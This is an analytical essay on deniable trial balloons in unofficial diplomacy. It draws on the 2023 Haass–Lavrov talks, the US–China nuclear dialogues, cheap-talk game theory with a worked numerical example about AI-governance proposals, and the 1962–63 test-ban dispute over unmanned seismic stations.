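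These statements are compatible, since a government can receive a report from a meeting without having sent anything to it. But Sullivan's denial was broad enough to cover trial balloons, so he would have been lying if he had known that an official had asked Haass's group to try out an idea. He could have denied it in good faith if a less senior official had suggested the idea to a former colleague and told nobody else. A denial is therefore safest when the person making it doesn't know the truth, and a White House that wanted such a denial would have to hide the trial balloon from its own national security adviser.

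Russia also played down the meeting. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova first called NBC's report "fake" and Western disinformation, according to *Former Senior US Officials Held Secret Talks With Russians*. She also wrote that Lavrov had met Council members on April 24 for "ordinary discussions" of world affairs, and that nobody had discussed a peace plan, according to Bloomberg's *Former Council on Foreign Relations Chief Defends Russia Meetings* (2023).

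Bradley Bowman, a former Senate aide, feared the talks sent an "implicit signal that we're desperate for a deal". Michael McFaul, a former ambassador to Moscow, said Ukrainians had to be present at any Track II negotiation to end the war. The pseudonymous blogger pwnallthethings, in *Unofficial meetings with Russian officials isn't diplomacy*, pointed out that readers could misunderstand the story in two ways, both bad for the administration. Those who thought Haass spoke for President Biden would conclude that Washington was breaking its promise to Ukraine. Those who thought he was acting in spite of Biden might conclude that peace was within reach and the White House was refusing it, so a successful denial would only have moved people from the first group to the second.

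The same blogger argued that the Russians had taken advantage of Haass and his colleagues. On this account, Lavrov had no reason to soften his terms for people who could give him nothing in return, while the Americans wanted to come home with a plan and were likely to concede too much, especially as the territory wasn't theirs. As evidence, the blogger cited a Foreign Affairs article in which Haass and Kupchan proposed a route to a ceasefire, claiming they wrote it after the meeting. The magazine had published it on April 13, eleven days before they saw Lavrov. The point about incentives could still be right, and it matters for trial balloons because an eager intermediary might offer things that no official had approved.

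Defenders replied that such talks were normal and useful. Trita Parsi of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, called Track II "intelligence gathering" about whether the other side's resolve was weakening. Drezner quoted the commentator Bill Kristol, who said the participants "didn't get jobs in the Biden Administration" and that its senior officials didn't think much of them. Kristol's remarks are a good reason to believe Sullivan, but they also suggest that the group would have been a poor choice for testing a White House idea. The White House would presumably have asked someone it trusted, and the public would then have found the denial harder to believe.

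Some people didn't believe the denial. In their September article *A White House Divided on Russia and Ukraine?*, Starr (2023) and the Russian analyst Andrei Piontkovsky accused Sullivan of lying when he claimed not to have known about the talks. Sullivan had made no such claim, and had discussed the meeting with reporters in July. They also argued that one participant's opinions closely matched those of Sullivan and CIA director William Burns. Critics could make the same argument about any real trial balloon, because officials are unlikely to test an idea that none of them likes.

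No evidence has emerged that anyone in the administration asked the group to raise anything, so the denial may well have been true. An administration that had sent a trial balloon would be in a worse position, because at least one participant could contradict its denial.

The exposure also harmed the participants. Haass complained of "nasty, ad hominem attacks", and a former Estonian official suggested that Estonians who had done the same would be in prison. Guest and colleagues warn that people who attend AI dialogues could lose credibility or damage their careers if outsiders think they are dealing improperly with an adversary. Deniability therefore shifts some of the risk of a proposal from the official to the participant who presents it, who may not have known how large that risk was.

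A public denial can also damage the idea itself. Suppose a newspaper reports that former American officials discussed mutual inspection of data centres in Singapore, and a White House spokesman says the United States has never considered it. Officials who liked the idea will find it harder to propose the following year than if nobody had mentioned it. They can explore an idea safely only while the exploration stays secret or nobody forces them to comment.

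### When a carrier is taken for an envoy

Deniability can also fail in the opposite way, when a private person with no instructions appears to speak for a government. Later the same month, a former American official who had taken part in talks with Russians gave Manley of The Moscow Times an anonymous interview. He said, "We made clear that the U.S. was prepared to work constructively" with Russia's security concerns, though that was not the administration's position. The newspaper itself described regular meetings "between the U.S. and officials in the Kremlin". It also reported him as saying that Washington had offered to help hold fair referendums in four occupied Ukrainian regions, and that Russia had apparently declined.

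Two days later, Euromaidan Press ran the story as *US offered Russia “fair” elections in occupied Ukraine in secret talks* (2023). Readers of that headline would naturally think the American government had made the offer. It may have, in some official conversation, or the former officials may have suggested referendums themselves and somebody later changed "we" to "Washington". Manley doesn't quote the sentence directly, so we can't tell which.

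The National Security Council responded that the United States had not "requested official or former officials to open a back channel" and said it was not passing messages through others. The Moscow Times added this statement and clarified that its source was a former official. Drezner, in *Those Track 1.5 Talks With Moscow Will Go Nowhere*, found the denial "pretty definitive". He thought the group could not be close to current policymakers because so few American foreign-policy experts would endorse the source's views. He had defended the earlier meeting, but now worried that the interview would weaken the case for Track II as a whole.

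An unauthorised proposal presented as the government's is worse for the government than the exposure of a real trial balloon, because it didn't choose the idea and may dislike it. If the other side believes the carrier, it may plan around an offer that doesn't exist and later accuse Washington of withdrawing it, much as Soviet leaders did in 1962–63 after a misunderstanding over how many inspections the Americans would accept under a test ban. Authorised carriers can cause the same problem. Pruitt thinks that in severe conflicts intermediaries often communicate better than the hostile parties could directly, but he warns that they may distort what they learn, for instance by wishfully overestimating each side's flexibility. The principals may therefore distrust even accurate messages.

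He recommends checking through a second channel. During the Oslo talks, Israel asked Egyptian President Hosni Mubarak to find out whether the Palestinian representative was accurately reporting the views of PLO chairman Yasser Arafat. An official who had sent an idea about inspections through one AI dialogue could ask about it through another, but then more people would know that the idea was hers.

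American participants also run a legal risk under the Logan Act, the 1799 law against unauthorised negotiation with foreign governments. Nobody has been convicted under it, and pwnallthethings calls it "dead law" and thinks a prosecution would almost certainly be unconstitutional. But a participant under investigation would have a strong reason to name the official who asked her to speak.

Organisers try to prevent such trouble by making everyone's status clear. Guest and colleagues advise facilitators to say that all participants represent only themselves, and to keep the conversation on AI rather than general relations between the countries. They suggest inviting people from several countries, with a range of views about China and the United States, so that the meeting looks less like private foreign policy. They also want participants to understand how little influence each of them has,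 so that nobody feels deceived when a participant's institution acts against the views that participant expressed.

Keeping the home government informed protects participants from the accusation that they acted without its knowledge, but it also gives sceptics a reason to think the government was involved, as Haass's group found. The advice to speak only for oneself is even harder to reconcile with trial balloons. A participant who follows it will tell the Chinese scientists that her question about inspectors is her own, even though an official in Washington asked her to raise it.

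## What an unofficial reaction tells a government

If the Chinese scientists believe that the question is the retired American's own, the official in Washington can still deny being behind it but learns less from their answers. A scientist who thinks the American is wondering aloud has no reason to ask anyone in Beijing what the government would say, and will probably give her own opinion. If she suspects that the State Department is behind the question, she is more likely to consult somebody first. Her answer will then be closer to her government's position, but Washington will find the idea harder to disown.

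The Chinese can disown their answer too. In March 2024, Chinese and American delegates held their countries' first semi-official nuclear talks in five years. The Americans worried that China might use or threaten nuclear weapons if it was losing a war over Taiwan. According to The Japan Times (2024), the Chinese delegates replied that they were "absolutely convinced" they could win such a war without nuclear weapons. They may have been sincere, but their answer didn't commit Beijing to anything or address what China would do if it started to lose.

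### Cheap talk

Economists call statements like this cheap talk. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) defines it as costless, nonbinding and unverifiable messages that may still change what the listener believes. The paper argues that such talk can be informative when the speaker wants the listener to believe it only if it is true. In its main example, Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, and a company must give her either a demanding job or an undemanding one. If she would be unhappy in a job that didn't match her ability, she will tell the truth and the company can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it regardless, she will claim high ability either way, and the company will learn nothing.

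Whether Washington can learn anything from a Chinese participant's interest in registering training runs depends on what Beijing would gain from an American proposal it meant to refuse. If a refusal would embarrass both governments and spoil their other talks, Beijing wants Washington to propose registration only if Beijing will agree, so a warm reaction is informative. But Beijing might welcome an offer it intended to refuse, because it would learn how much disclosure Washington would accept. It would then want the Americans to expect a yes whether or not it planned to agree. Cheap talk conveys nothing in such a case, according to *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky 2024), notes for an MIT course, because the speaker wants the listener to act the same way whatever the truth is.

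Most real cases probably fall in between. Farrell and Rabin describe a model by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel in which the speaker wants to mislead the listener, but only by a limited amount. The speaker can then communicate something by being vague. Suppose China would accept some number of data-centre inspections a year between 0 and 100, and the Americans think every number equally likely. A Chinese delegate thinking ahead to the bargaining always wants them to believe a figure ten lower than the truth. They can't trust an exact number from him, because if they add ten to whatever he says, he will subtract another ten.

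But he can honestly choose between "a few" and "a lot" if both sides understand the dividing line to be 70. "A few" then means 0 to 70, or 35 on average, and "a lot" means 70 to 100, or 85 on average. If his government would accept exactly 70, he wants the Americans to believe 60, which is equally far from 35 and 85. Below 70 he does better by saying "a few", and above 70 by saying "a lot", so he has no reason to lie. If he wanted to understate the number by 25 or more, no dividing line would keep him honest, and the Americans would learn nothing from his answer.

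An unofficial conversation might show whether Beijing has any interest in inspections, but not how many it would accept. This is a problem for supporters of trial balloons, because officials need deniability most when their offers are detailed.

Cheap talk is even less useful for finding out whether a government would keep an agreement. Farrell and Rabin discuss the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does. Each wants the other to cooperate, so each will promise to cooperate regardless of what he intends. If each government would prefer to hide its own training runs while reading about the other's, delegates from both sides will endorse honest registration. At best, a trial balloon can help an official decide whether to start negotiations. She would still need inspectors, or something like them, to find out whether China was registering everything.

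Even when interests match, the listener may ignore everything the speaker says, and then the speaker has no reason to choose his words carefully. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and one always exists. Farrell and Rabin find it unrealistic for people who share a language. They think listeners start from the ordinary meaning of a statement and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. They add that real people seem to lie less than the theory predicts. That is encouraging for talks between two AI researchers who have known each other for years, but perhaps less so for talks between delegates who are following instructions.

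### A worked example

An American official thinks there is a 20% chance that China would accept official talks on registering training runs. (The numbers here are illustrative.) She can test the idea at either of two meetings. At the first, the Chinese participants are only loosely connected to their government. They react warmly 70% of the time if China would accept and 40% of the time if it would not, since some are polite and others just like the idea. At the second meeting, the participants are well briefed, and the figures are 80% and 10%.

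In 100 such situations, China would accept in 20 and refuse in 80. The reactions would come out like this:

| | Loosely connected | Well briefed |
|---|---|---|
| Warm reaction, and China would accept | 20 × 0.7 = 14 | 20 × 0.8 = 16 |
| Warm reaction, but China would refuse | 80 × 0.4 = 32 | 80 × 0.1 = 8 |
| All warm reactions | 46 | 24 |
| Chance of acceptance after a warm reaction | 14 ÷ 46 ≈ 30% | 16 ÷ 24 ≈ 67% |

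China is still more likely to refuse than to accept after a warm reaction at the first meeting, but twice as likely to accept as to refuse after a warm reaction at the second.

Suppose the official values acceptance at 100 and an official refusal at −40. If she proposes the talks without testing the idea, her expected value is 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 40 = −12, so she would do better to stay quiet. If she proposes them only after a warm reaction from the loosely connected group, it is 0.14 × 100 − 0.32 × 40 = 1.2. With the well-briefed group, it is 0.16 × 100 − 0.08 × 40 = 12.8. Both tests are worth following, but the first only barely. A proposal is worth making if the chance of acceptance is above 40 ÷ 140, or about 29%, and a warm reaction from the loosely connected group raises that chance to 30%. If that group were slightly more polite and reacted warmly to 45% of the ideas China would refuse,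 following its advice would be worth −0.4, and she should ignore it.

The test may become public. If exposure also means a loss of 40, the official should subtract 40 times the chance of exposure from the test's value. The loosely connected group is then worth using only if the chance of exposure is below 1.2 ÷ 40, or 3%. For the well-briefed group, the limit is 12.8 ÷ 40, or 32%.

Well-connected participants are probably easier to expose, because more officials know what they are doing and journalists find them more interesting. In this example, they are usually worth the extra risk. If the loosely connected group has a 1% chance of exposure, testing the idea there is worth 0.8. The well-connected group remains the better choice until its chance of exposure reaches 30%. Above 32%, using it is worse than not testing the idea.

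The comparison changes if exposure does more damage at one meeting than at the other. Founders Pledge notes that high-level participants on one side tend to attract high-level participants on the other, so well-briefed Chinese participants will often be talking to recent American officials, whom Washington would struggle to disown. Suppose exposure of that meeting does 80 units of damage, while exposure of a meeting between university scientists does 10 because the denial is believable. The official can then accept a 16% chance of exposure at the first meeting and a 12% chance at the second. Deniability makes up for most of the weakness of the scientists' information, but only because exposure does eight times as much damage at the first meeting.

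The example leaves out what China learns from the question. Even if China would never accept registration, its participants can report that Americans are asking about it.

### Warm words from people who don't decide

American experts spent years asking China for official nuclear talks, and received a warm reaction that turned out to be wrong. Santoro (2022) recalls in *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues* that, after Presidents Obama and Xi met at Sunnylands in California in 2013, Chinese experts indicated that Beijing might soon be ready for such talks. Several said they would recommend this to Chinese officials. In February 2015, about 80 people from the two countries, including officials and military officers, met in Beijing in a private capacity. Cossa, Glosserman and Santoro (2015) report in *US-China Strategic Nuclear Relations* that the Chinese participants still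 insisted conditions were not ripe, though some said they too wanted stronger official talks. The question was still open in late 2020, when a workshop report by CGSR, a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, mentioned frustration with China's failure to agree.

The Americans openly wanted official talks, so this was not a trial balloon. But the question was the same one the official in the worked example wants to ask, and these participants were much better connected than most AI scientists. The Chinese experts may even have sincerely favoured official talks and recommended them to Beijing, only for the government to turn the recommendation down.

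Politeness may also have raised expectations. Cossa and colleagues wrote that in 2015 both sides were eager to present relations "in the best possible light". They also described the discussions as candid, and the Chinese plainly refused several American requests. But a participant who doesn't want to spoil the mood can call an idea interesting and say no more, and an American hoping for progress might report this as a warm reaction.

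Prepared statements usually err in the other direction. Santoro says that in the first rounds of the nuclear dialogues, the Chinese side offered mainly "pre-cooked talking points", and the two sides needed several years before they could work on ideas together. If someone had made a suggestion about inspectors in one of those early rounds, the Chinese side would probably have recited China's existing position, and the official would have learned nothing about whether that position could change.

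Some disagreements in those rounds were about words. Chinese experts were reluctant to use the word "deterrence", which to them suggested blackmail, and would not say that China was modernising its arsenal to strengthen deterrence of the United States. A Chinese participant who reacts coldly to "inspection" may likewise be objecting to the word, and may be more open to an arrangement under another name.

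A participant who speaks to foreign counterparts in front of colleagues has two audiences. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) shows that a second audience can make a speaker more or less honest with the first. Colleagues who will report to Beijing may stop a Chinese scientist from hinting at a concession that her government would never make. They may also lead her to reject an idea that she likes and that Beijing might have considered. If she gives her frank opinion later at the bar, no colleague is there to correct her, but she is still speaking only for herself.

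Many people attend AI safety dialogues because they want the two countries to cooperate, so their warmth toward a proposal is less informative. Mediators have a similar problem. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, argues that a mediator who only wants to prevent a war has a reason to tell each side that its enemy will fight unless offered a concession. Both sides know this and may not believe the mediator even when the warning is true. They are more likely to believe a mediator who shares their interests. Kydd's example is Viktor Chernomyrdin, the Russian envoy who went to Belgrade in 1999 while NATO was bombing Serbia. Russia sympathised with Serbia, so the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević had reason to believe the Russians when they told him to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously.

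Kydd (2005), in *The Honest Broker*, likewise finds that mediators who care only about cooperation do not build trust effectively. These models concern third parties, and a participant in a US–China dialogue belongs to one of the two sides, but the lesson about motives still seems to apply. An official in Washington should pay more attention if a Chinese military researcher who distrusts Americans says registration might be possible than if a scientist who has campaigned for registration says so.

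A government may still be tempted to bluff when it communicates through an intermediary. Kydd points out that a government with a reason to mislead its opponent has the same reason to mislead a mediator the opponent trusts. If Beijing wants Washington to think it would never admit inspectors, it will want a retired diplomat carrying messages in Singapore to think so too.

### Unequal ties to government

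Guest and colleagues think the closer government ties on the Chinese side may affect what Chinese participants can say and how foreigners interpret it. *Track 1.5/2 Security Dialogues with China* (Wheeler, 2014), written for an assessment of Chinese nuclear weapons ordered by Congress, describes the organisations that sent people to the nuclear dialogues. Former military officers founded one of them, and another reportedly belongs to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. When the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association opened in 2001, a vice-premier said its job was to convey China's "principled stance and policy" abroad. American participants told Wheeler that the Chinese said they held regular coordination sessions before the meetings.

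The American side was much less orderly. Members of the same delegation often disagreed with one another in front of the Chinese, even when they had come only to explain American policy. No American organisation, official or private, tracked all the nuclear dialogues.

A trial balloon should therefore work better from Washington to Beijing than the other way around. An American official who floats an idea may hear a reaction that Chinese participants have discussed with each other and perhaps with a ministry. A Chinese official who does the same may hear five opinions from five Americans and have to guess which, if any, is close to the White House's view. The American is more likely to have the well-briefed group from the worked example.

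But close ties to a government help only if the participants answer honestly. Wheeler found that the Chinese were skilled at avoiding questions they didn't want to answer, and reluctant to send their best-connected strategists. The Americans said the Chinese avoided discussing, for example, when China might join arms control negotiations. Wheeler lists floating trial balloons among the uses of these dialogues but gives no example of one. The study concludes that Americans learned only a modest amount about Chinese nuclear intentions, and learned it slowly over many meetings. An official who must decide by spring whether to propose registration may not be able to wait that long.

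### Deception and intelligence collection

A government that briefs its participants can also tell them to mislead. Suppose that when China would refuse registration talks, there is a one-in-four chance that Beijing tells the well-briefed group to feign interest. The group would then react warmly to 32.5% of the ideas that China would refuse, instead of 10%. After a warm reaction, the chance that China would accept would be 38% instead of 67%, and the value of the test would fall from 12.8 to 5.6.

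Governments have used unofficial contacts to deceive foreigners before. In *'Spies and Lies'*, an interview with Kuo (2023), Alex Joske, a former analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, described the China Reform Forum, a Beijing think tank that presented itself as reformist and close to the leadership. Joske found that a bureau of the Ministry of State Security had run it from the beginning. The bureau's officers posed as scholars, told visitors that China would inevitably become democratic, and offered to introduce them to other reformers. The American embassy treated many of these officers as sources and quoted them in dozens of cables. Joske thinks the operation even helped shape Washington's policy of encouraging China to become a "responsible stakeholder", though he acknowledges that some scholars still believe China sincerely intended a peaceful rise before Xi came to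 power.

Similar suspicions surrounded unofficial contacts during the Cold War. Founders Pledge notes that the Soviet and East German intelligence services funded Western peace movements and placed agents in them. Kraft and Sachse (2020) write in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* that the scientists who ran Pugwash always had to watch for manipulation by Moscow, while critics in the West called them naive or worse. Participants were supposed to set aside national allegiances and reason together as scientists, but Kraft and Sachse found constant posturing along national and bloc lines.

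Lying about a specific proposal is riskier than lying about the distant future. The China Reform Forum's officers could promise democracy for years, and no one could prove them wrong. If a Chinese participant says that Beijing would accept talks on registration, Washington can propose them and get an answer within months. A false assurance would damage the participant's credibility and make the next signal through that dialogue less useful to Beijing. Feigning reluctance is safer, because Washington may then drop the idea and never learn that China would have accepted it.

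Intelligence officers may attend just to listen. One of Founders Pledge's interviewees said that some dialogues are "stacked with collectors" from the Ministry of State Security and elsewhere. Founders Pledge regards their presence as evidence that the government takes the meeting seriously, which would suit an official who wants Beijing to notice her idea about inspectors. She has more to fear if a collector works out where the idea came from. He may note that the American who raised it at the meeting had never shown any interest in data centres before, or seemed to be reading the question from a card.

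### Comparing and checking reactions

Founders Pledge suggests that organisers warn participants beforehand that some of the people they meet may have other roles. Afterwards, organisers can debrief participants and discuss which claims to doubt, which Founders Pledge calls "hotwashing". It also suggests asking for evidence, or noting in reports to officials that a claim came without any. Organisers can also compare what people say in different dialogues to find claims that several sources support or to detect a coordinated influence campaign.

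Comparing reactions from several dialogues could help a good deal if the reactions were independent. In the worked example, one warm reaction from a loosely connected group raises the chance of acceptance to 30%. Two such reactions from separate groups would raise it to 43%, and four to 70%, slightly higher than one warm reaction from a well-briefed group would. But if the Chinese participants have agreed beforehand what to say, the second, third and fourth reactions add no information.

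Separate groups are also hard to find. In October 2025 the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American organisation, held a security dialogue in Guizhou, China, with a Chinese strategic-studies foundation. The following week it met a different Chinese partner, the China-U.S. Green Fund, in Beijing. The National Committee's *Consensus Agreement* (2025) from the Beijing meeting lists AI among the subjects discussed. An official who heard similar remarks from both meetings could compare two Chinese partners, but the same American organisation convened both meetings.

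Someone would also have to compare reactions across dialogues. When a Pentagon agency brought experts on these dialogues together in 2008, many of them had never met, Wheeler reports. Founders Pledge still describes coordination between dialogues as ad hoc and very limited. Better coordination, however, would make a trial balloon harder to deny. If Americans at four meetings all asked about reciprocal inspections in the same month, the Chinese would conclude that someone in Washington had sent them.

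Debriefing is most useful against clumsy exaggeration. A participant can tell colleagues that a claim sounded rehearsed, or that one Chinese delegate contradicted another. Debriefing is less likely to expose a careful deception, since the diplomats who quoted the China Reform Forum's officers were professionals with plenty of time to compare notes. Demanding evidence works best for factual claims. If a Chinese scientist says that no large training run is under way, American analysts can check this against what they know about chip purchases. No such evidence could prove that a government would agree to talks it had not yet considered.

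Officials can also watch how the other government treats the dialogue. Founders Pledge recommends noticing who attends and whom the others defer to, which can be revealing even if nobody speaks honestly. The nuclear dialogues offer some support for this. As late as 2017, prominent Chinese experts spoke of building a "constructive nuclear relationship". From 2018, Santoro writes, the seniority and quality of the Chinese participants fell sharply, and by 2019 there was hardly anything positive to report. Evidence of a rapid Chinese nuclear build-up appeared during the pandemic. Attendance had been a better guide than what participants said, but it could show only that Beijing was losing interest in the dialogue, not what it thought of any particular proposal.

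## Seismic monitoring and inspection quotas in the 1962–63 test ban talks

American archives hold much better evidence about an older dispute over foreign inspectors, including letters, telegrams and a White House tape recording from the time. In 1962 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests but could not agree on how often foreigners could inspect suspicious sites on Soviet soil. That September, scientists at a Pugwash conference suggested unmanned seismic stations, which might reduce the need for visits. Three weeks later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to accept a few of these stations. American and Soviet officials were also privately discussing the number of visits, and the two governments later gave opposite accounts of what the Americans had said.

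### Earthquakes and explosions

A nuclear explosion in the air scatters radioactive debris that other countries can collect, but debris from an underground explosion mostly stays in the rock. Foreign observers therefore have to rely on seismometers, which record vibrations in the ground. In 1958 Western and Soviet experts concluded that 170 control posts could detect 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons, the energy of 5,000 tons of TNT (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). But earthquakes also cause vibrations, so detecting a tremor does not establish what caused it. In March 1962 American and British specialists saw no prospect of identifying an event as an explosion from seismic records alone, according to their draft conclusions, which accompany *Memorandum from Brown to McNamara, March 20* (Brown, 1962).

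Washington therefore wanted inspectors to go to the source of an unexplained tremor and look for signs of a test. According to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year in August 1960, when the Americans were suggesting 20, but withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". The suspicion had some basis. Burr and Montford write that American officials did see inspection as a way to open up Soviet society. They also quote Khrushchev's memoirs, in which he said inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

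The Americans derived their inspection quota from the number of tremors that nobody could identify. Arthur Dean, their chief negotiator, later explained that the rule was one inspection for every five such tremors. Soviet scientists estimated that there were no more than 60 a year, which gave 12 inspections. American scientists thought there might be 100, which gave 20.

A larger inspection quota made a cheat more likely to be caught. Suppose the Soviet Union has 50 unidentified tremors in a year, five of them are secret tests, and inspectors choose at random. Their chance of visiting at least one test site would be 28% with three visits, 55% with seven and 69% with ten. If only one of the 50 tremors is a test, the chances fall to 6%, 14% and 20%. Governments could improve these odds by using intelligence to choose the sites. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966),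 a history based partly on interviews with American participants, reports that the Western powers insisted on choosing the sites for this reason.

Even inspectors who reached the right place might not be able to prove a violation. Jacobson and Stein report that after hearings in 1960 some members of Congress thought an inspection had almost no chance of finding evidence. If they were right, the difference between three inspections and ten mattered less for catching violations than for persuading the Senate to approve a treaty.

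At the same hearings, Richard Latter of the RAND Corporation showed that better monitoring could make up for fewer visits. He calculated that with 21 control posts in the Soviet Union, about 53 tremors a year above a certain size would remain unidentified. Adding four posts would cut that number to 20. If inspectors could visit 30% of the unidentified tremors, the quota would drop from 16 visits a year to 6. He assumed staffed posts, but by the same reasoning, unstaffed instruments might help too.

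### How a black box would work

People soon called the sealed station a "black box". President Kennedy read a description of it aloud on September 29, 1962, at a meeting he secretly recorded (transcript published by Naftali and Zelikow in *Meeting on the Soviet Union on 29 September 1962*). The host government would install self-contained instruments sealed against tampering. It would periodically return them to an international commission for inspection and repair, and hand over all the records. The commission could then compare the box's recording of a tremor with recordings of the same tremor from elsewhere. No foreigner would have to live at the station or visit it.

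Kennedy asked whether the Soviets could "bug" the instruments. Jerome Wiesner, his science adviser, thought it would be hard, because seismic stations outside the Soviet Union would record the same events and analysts could compare the two sets of signals. Wiesner would also have liked the instruments to report regularly, though he wasn't yet sure this was necessary.

He was sure that the number of boxes mattered. The purpose was to have a station close to every tremor, since a close record usually shows whether the cause was an earthquake. He first said this would take hundreds of stations, then 100 or 200, "or maybe 50". He said two or three would make no difference. Location mattered too, because traffic, waves and wind shake the ground and can hide a weak signal. The following January, the United States gave the Soviets a list of possible American sites, which put the background noise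 at 1 to 2 millimicrons in Baker, Oregon, and about 25 in Palisades, New York.

Even a large seismic network would have left some tremors unexplained. Charles Bohlen, a former ambassador to Moscow, objected that these were the only ones that mattered. Wiesner replied that Bohlen should start by assuming the Soviets did not mean to cheat, and ask what would reassure both sides. He thought a determined government could get away with one or two explosions under any system, but not with a long series. He still wanted some compulsory inspections in the earthquake zones.

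### From the conference to Khrushchev's letter

Pugwash held two conferences in England that summer. The Cambridge meeting in late August had about 50 participants and dealt with disarmament, while the London meeting in early September had about 200 and covered a wide range of subjects. *Pugwash 1962* (Dyson, 1962) reports that everyone who attended both found the smaller one more pleasant and much more useful. Two British participants, the geophysicist Edward Bullard and William Penney, became linked with the idea of unmanned stations. A group of scientists signed a statement saying that governments should consider the idea, and Wiesner understood that Bullard, Penney and several others had worked on the text.

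According to Wiesner, the statement called only for "enough" stations, without giving a number. This may have helped the scientists agree, since the Americans could imagine a hundred stations and the Soviets three. As in the example of the delegate who can honestly say only "a few" or "a lot", each government could learn from the vague answer that the other side was interested, but not how many stations it had in mind.

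Before the conferences, Khrushchev had shown little interest in any foreign check. When an American diplomat told him that suspicious events would still need verification, he dismissed this, saying the Americans could detect anything from outside, according to a record in the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. On September 28 he wrote to Kennedy through a secret channel (Khrushchev, 1962, *Khrushchev to Kennedy*). He asked whether the president had noticed the suggestion of "British scientists Bullard and Penney", which he described as "a sort of mechanical control without men". He said his government had thought it over and could accept it if this made agreement easier, and he proposed stations near the borders of the nuclear powers and two or three inside each country. He added that American and Soviet scientists at the conference had both approved, so the governments could "move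 ahead quickly".

Kennedy discussed the letter the next day with Bohlen and Llewellyn Thompson, another former ambassador. When Wiesner joined them, Kennedy read him the passage without revealing that Khrushchev had written it, saying only that it came from "one of their people that came to us". Wiesner already had the Pugwash statement and had started a study of how many stations would be needed. The idea had reached the top of both governments within about three weeks of the London conference.

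In *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, Kennedy replied on October 8 that the suggestions deserved "intensive development". He also said that two or three stations in the earthquake zones were far too few and that a modest number of inspections would still be necessary. Scientists who had attended the conference agreed that inspection remained a problem. Bevard (1962) reported in *Faculty Group Speaks On Consequences Of Pugwash Conference* that participants in a Harvard panel that autumn called inspection the main obstacle to a test ban.

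After the Cuban missile crisis in October, Khrushchev wrote on December 19 that he and Kennedy could now solve the "far simpler question" of nuclear tests. He named three places in the Soviet Union for automatic stations and accepted two or three inspections a year. Kennedy replied on December 28 with *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (Kennedy, 1963), which he released in January. He objected that all three places lay outside the areas with the most earthquakes, and that stations there would help detect tremors but not identify them. He wanted several near Kamchatka and Tashkent, with American or international observers visiting periodically to set portable seismometers beside the sealed ones. On January 7 Khrushchev agreed to move two of the stations.

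Officials then met ten times in New York and Washington before the end of January. The Soviets handed over a list of 73 permanent seismic stations in their country, according to another U.S. State Department *Editorial Note*. The Americans listed ten Soviet locations where they wanted boxes.

At the January 22 meeting, the two sides turned out to disagree about the purpose of the automatic stations. According to a U.S. State Department memorandum of that day's conversation, Soviet negotiator Semyon Tsarapkin said the stations would only check that the Soviet national network was working properly, and three were enough for that. The Americans and British wanted the stations to help identify tremors, which required more of them. The scientists' statement had not settled how many were needed, and more discussion of the number could not settle it while the purpose was in dispute.

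### Whose idea it was

Politicians usually like to take credit for a popular proposal, but each government attributed this one to somebody else.

| Date | Speaker | Whose idea |
|---|---|---|
| September 28, 1962 | Khrushchev | The British scientists Bullard and Penney |
| October 8, 1962 | Kennedy | Singled out Bullard and Penney's suggestions |
| December 19, 1962 | Khrushchev, as Kennedy summarised his letter | A British proposal that the United States had accepted |
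| December 28, 1962 | Kennedy | Reported to him as a Soviet proposal |
| January 22, 1963 | Nikolai Fedorenko, a Soviet negotiator | "A Western idea" |
| 2025 | British Pugwash | American and Russian scientists |

The last entry comes from a booklet by British Pugwash (2025), which says the scientists developed the idea at a 1962 meeting and does not mention the British. British Pugwash published it more than sixty years later and has an interest in the story, so it is weaker evidence than the letters. The scientists also did not invent unmanned stations at the London conference. Wiesner told the meeting on September 29 that a very thorough study of such stations had taken place "a couple of years ago". Pugwash may still have revived the black box and made it acceptable to Moscow.

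On the tape, Kennedy asks, "Who are Bullard and Penney? Are they very good?" This is strong evidence that he had not planted the suggestion, because he had no reason to pretend ignorance to his own science adviser. Wiesner, too, seemed to have learned of the proposal from the statement. Kennedy's December letter also said that none of the American signers represented the government or had "discussed the matter with responsible officials". This was convenient to tell an adversary, but it is consistent with the tape. A less senior official could still have mentioned the idea to a friend before the friend flew to England, although nothing in these documents suggests it.

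American officials did use the conferences to pass an arms control speech to Soviet participants. In *Personal Notes on the "Pugwash" Conferences on Science & World Affairs*, Brennan (1963) describes how a contact in the office of the secretary of defence air-mailed copies of a speech by Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary, to London. Brennan and another participant handed it to Soviet colleagues, one of whom said he could agree with most of it and promised to circulate it at home. But Gilpatric had given the speech in public under his own name, so the government was not testing an idea it might later disown.

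Brennan, an analyst at the Hudson Institute, passed on ideas of his own in much the same way. He showed the Soviet physicist Lev Artsimovich a sketch of a lock that would stop a field commander from using a nuclear weapon without a code from headquarters. Artsimovich pointed out that the headquarters would become an attractive target, and took the sketch with him. Brennan's notes contain no record of an official asking him to raise the idea. Someone in Moscow who received the sketch and the Gilpatric speech together might well have assumed that both came from the Pentagon.

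The British government is a better candidate than the American one because Penney was deputy chairman of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority, a public body. If ministers had approved his suggestion, it would meet the first condition for a trial balloon, though Britain would have had trouble disowning someone so senior in its atomic energy programme. But these documents contain no record of such approval. Khrushchev first credited the idea to Bullard and Penney as scientists. He called it a British proposal only in December, when doing so helped him argue that the West had already accepted it.

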